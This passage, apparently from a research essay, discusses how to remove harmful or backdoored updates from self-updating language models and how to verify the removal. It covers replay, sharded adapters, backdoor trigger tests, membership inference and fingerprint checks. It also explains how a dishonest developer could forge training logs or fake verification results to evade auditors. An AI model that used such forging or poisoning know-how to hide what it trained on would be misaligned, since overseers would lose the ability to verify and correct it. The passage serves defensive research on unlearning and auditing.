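A developer can also organise training so that there is less to repeat. SISA, which Thudi and colleagues describe, divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' answers. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it. Abdullah X mentions a related system, S3T, which keeps data apart in a sequence of small trainable components.

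For a self-updating model, the components could be adapters. In the design from the previous section, every night's adapter starts from one fixed version. A compromise would be to start a new adapter from the fixed version every ten nights and let updates build on one another only within those ten. After a harmful update on a random night, the operator would have to repeat the training for 4.5 later nights on average, compared with 49.5 in a single chain of 100 nights.

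Training each night's adapter separately makes learning less efficient. Suppose a one-weight model starts at 0 and each night's training moves it halfway to a target of 1. If each night continues from the previous one, the weight reaches 0.999 after ten nights. If each night starts from 0 instead, every adapter is +0.5. Adding the ten adapters gives 5, far past the target, and averaging them gives 0.5, no better than after one night. Better ways of merging exist, but no adapter's training can build on what the others have learned.

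To keep the groups apart, the operator would also have to generate each group's training text using only the fixed version and that group's adapter.

### When the model wrote the data

Everything so far assumes that the later training data would have been the same without the harmful update. Suppose a model with one weight sets itself a target each night of twice its current weight, then moves the weight halfway to that target. The weight is 1 before a harmful update raises it to 2, and two ordinary nights follow.

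| What happens | Starting weight | First target | Next weight | Second target | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful update | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Harmful update first | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Replay with the stored targets | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 4.25 |

Replay starts from the right weight and performs every step correctly, but it gives 4.25, which removes only a ninth of the damage, because the targets of 4 and 6 came from a model that the harmful update had already changed. FedRecover's formula also gives 4.25, even with an exact Hessian. Plain subtraction gives 3.5, which is closer to the correct value.

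To get 2.25, the model has to write its training data again. In a system like SEAL, the operator would keep the external passages and discard every self-edit written after the harmful update. The rebuilt model would then write new self-edits for the same passages, one update at a time. Any reinforcement learning done after the harmful update would also have to be repeated.

Even this doesn't produce a single correct model, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the one-weight model writes a target of either 1.5 or 2.5 times its weight, with equal probability. Without the harmful update, its weight after two nights can be 1.56, 2.19 or 3.06, and is 2.25 on average. Storing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the same seed can produce different text once the weights differ.

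A simpler option is to have the last version from before the harmful update write all the replacement text. In the toy case, this version has a weight of 1 and writes a target of 2 on both nights, so the weight goes to 1.5 and then 1.75. This is below the correct value of 2.25, because the old version doesn't improve between nights, but it is much closer than 4.25. The operator can also produce all the text at once instead of waiting for each new version.

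Users' conversations can't be recreated, and they reflect the model version the users were talking to. An operator who wants to use replay should therefore record the source of each training example, including the model version if a model wrote the example or a user was responding to a model. Abdullah X replayed only stored text, and no one seems to have published a test of replay on text that a model wrote for itself.

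### Comparing the result with a retrained model

After removing harmful data, the operator needs to know whether its influence is gone, and may also have to convince others. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate goals. *Completeness* means that the removed data no longer influences the model, and *correctness* means that the server followed the agreed procedure. Tests on the finished model provide evidence of completeness but can't establish correctness, because a dishonest server could make up the results.

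One test they list is accuracy on the removed data, and they give a drop of more than 90% as an example of success. That would be the wrong standard for many deletion requests. After FedEraser removed a client's census records, the model still classified about 84% of them correctly, presumably because they resembled other clients' records. A model retrained without those records could do the same.

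Nguyen and colleagues also suggest measuring the distance to a retrained model, between either the weights or the outputs. This is closer to the goal of removal, but the distance is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two valid reference models would be. When Abdullah X removed 1% of the examples from late in the smaller Pythia run, the model from exact replay and the one retrained on rearranged microbatches were 1.95 apart. Removing a random 5% left them 3.19 apart. Neither model had trained on the removed examples after the starting point.

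The problem is worse when the model generates its own data at random. In the toy case, an undamaged model can end as high as 3.06, and a model that still has the harmful update can end at 3.13. An operator could easily compare that damaged model with a single retrained one and conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Testing for the backdoor

If the operator knows the trigger, the most direct test is to try it on the rebuilt model. Such tests have had mixed results. *Position* (2026), a paper by Yoon, Jun and No about the meaning of "unlearning", summarises experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which every example to be removed was poisoned. Existing removal methods often failed to remove the unwanted behaviour across several kinds of attack and model.

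*MUBox* (2025) reports better results for backdoors. All but five of the methods it tested made the trigger ineffective while keeping accuracy high. But the results varied with the attack. In tests with deliberately mislabelled images, one method could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. These findings are compatible with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, since success depends on the method and the attack. An operator therefore can't assume that a removal method that worked for deletion requests will also work against poisoned data.

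The *MUBox* tests also assume that the operator has found all the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, consider the more realistic case where the operator has found only some of it. Even full retraining then fails, because training on the remaining poisoned examples puts the backdoor back. Their method changes the trained model directly and is designed to work from a partial list of the poisoned data. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

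If the operator misses some poisoned examples, exact replay will train on them again, as retraining would, and the result will still match its reference bit for bit. In a self-updating model, the missed examples may include text that the model wrote after learning the harmful behaviour.

A behaviour test also needs a baseline from before training. After exact removal of the 400 examples from Llama 3.2 1B, the model's scores on questions about them had almost the same distribution as before the removal. The model may have learned little from the examples in the first place, but Abdullah X hadn't tested it before training and so couldn't tell.

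### Membership inference and hidden marks

Membership inference, the attack used to test FedEraser, is another common way to check removal. Rezaei and colleagues used it after removing 4 of 29 books from an OLMo model. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect attack. The score was 1.00 before removal and 0.45 for a model that had never trained on the four books. MSA lowered the score to 0.37 with the most recent suitable version, but to 0.04 with a much older one.

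The paper's table counts any score below 0.45 as a full success, but 0.04 is almost as revealing as 0.96, because an attacker can reverse the attack's answers. The four books now stand out as unusually unfamiliar to the model. A separate measure of privacy leakage in the same experiment, where zero is ideal, also shows this problem. MSA scored 15 with the recent version and 74 with the old one.

*VeriFi* (2022) gives clients leaving a federated learning system a way to check whether the global model has lost their contribution. A client can test the model on the hardest and most distinctive examples in its own data. If the contribution is gone, the model should do worse on them.

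*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026) instead has each client hide a *fingerprint*, a small, distinctive change, in its updates during training. After removal, the client queries the model with marked data and calculates how strongly the fingerprint still affects the answers. The removal passes if the effect is below a threshold. In experiments with 100 clients on photographs, handwritten characters and chest X-rays, removal was 1.8 to 3.1 times as fast as retraining, and it passed the fingerprint check on all three.

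There is little evidence that the check works. Goswami and colleagues report no error rates and no trial in which the server skipped the removal, so it's unclear whether the check would detect a skipped removal. The fingerprint could also disappear for reasons other than the removal. Their method adds random noise to the remaining clients' stored updates, which might hide a faint mark, and it reapplies those updates without correcting for forward coupling. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023), checks that use backdoors as marks are similarly limited, because they work only with a certain probability and only for the data that carry the mark.

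### Why weights and logs can't prove what data were used

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can prove from the weights alone that data was removed, because different data can produce the same model. Suppose a model has one weight, and each update moves it halfway to the average target in a batch. A batch with targets of 1 and 3 and a batch with targets of 2 and 2 both average 2, so they lead to the same new weight. If someone asks for the example with target 3 to be removed, the developer could claim to have trained on the second batch instead.

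A training log doesn't necessarily prove that the harmful data was left out, because the developer can rewrite it. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The developer leaves every saved version of the model as it is, but replaces each batch in the log that contained the unwanted example with another batch that would have produced nearly the same change. A checker who repeats a step from the forged log gets almost the recorded result. Checkers normally have to accept small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

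They prove that forging becomes easier as batches get larger, because the averages of large random batches are close together. They tried it on a small network trained on handwritten digits. To forge each step, they drew many random batches without the unwanted image and picked the best match. With batches of 1,000 images, the recalculated weights differed from the recorded ones by about one part in a million on their distance measure. Even when they could draw from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference stayed below 0.0001.

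Hmm, poisoned data may be harder to hide in this way.

The proof assumes that the replacement examples come from the same source as the originals. If a poisoned example has a target of 40 and all clean targets lie between 0 and 4, no clean batch can match the average of a small batch that contains the poisoned example. This is an inference from the toy case, and Thudi and colleagues tested only ordinary images.

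Exact replay also makes forging harder. The forged batches in their experiment produced weights close to the recorded ones, but not identical. A checker with the same GPU and software as the original run could require an exact match, as Abdullah X did, and would reject such a log. Forging is still possible, because some different batches give identical results, like the two in the example. A dishonest operator could also replace both the log and the codes that protect it, as Abdullah X acknowledges.

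Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only which procedure it carried out, and needs outside scrutiny to do so. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to prove this with cryptography. The server first proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the removal procedure correctly and that the new dataset doesn't contain the example it was asked to delete. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such proofs take a lot of computation and scale poorly to large models. Trusted hardware is faster, but often has too little protected memory for large models.

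This kind of proof has a gap when a model trains on data it wrote itself. In the example with the stored targets, an operator could validly prove that the replay left out the harmful update and that every step was correct, but the weight would still be 4.25.

### Checks without a retrained reference

After a real incident, the operator of a self-updating model has no retrained model to compare it with, because the text that an undamaged model would have written doesn't exist. The operator can still run the following checks, although applying them to self-updating models is an inference from the work above.

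The operator can give the rebuilt model and the version from before the harmful update the same inputs, including any known trigger, and compare how often each misbehaves. The earlier version is a baseline for the harmful behaviour, but it can't be used to judge anything the model learned later. The operator can also check the log to confirm that the rebuilt model didn't train on text written by any version that contained the harmful update. This check works even when the trigger is unknown, but only if the log is accurate and the operator knows when the harmful update happened.

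Invented facts hidden in the training data could show how far an update has spread. Suppose the operator adds 20 new ones each night, such as the number of arches on a bridge that doesn't exist. After removing night 12, the operator asks the model about that night's facts, with ten possible answers to each question. A model that never learned them should get about 2 of the 20 right by guessing. If the model gets 12 right, something from that night has survived, and the operator can search the later training text for the invented facts. A score of 2 would not show as clearly that the night's effect is gone, because harmful traits can pass through text that doesn't mention them.

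Before relying on any removal method, an operator could test it on two copies of the same model. One copy is given a harmless but unusual habit, such as a preference for owls, and both then update themselves for 20 nights on the same outside material. The operator removes the habit from the first copy and compares the result with the second, which never had it. Because the copies generate text partly at random, the operator would need several pairs to see how much copies without the habit differ from one another. The test would supply the retrained reference that is missing after a real incident, but it would require running every night's training at least twice.
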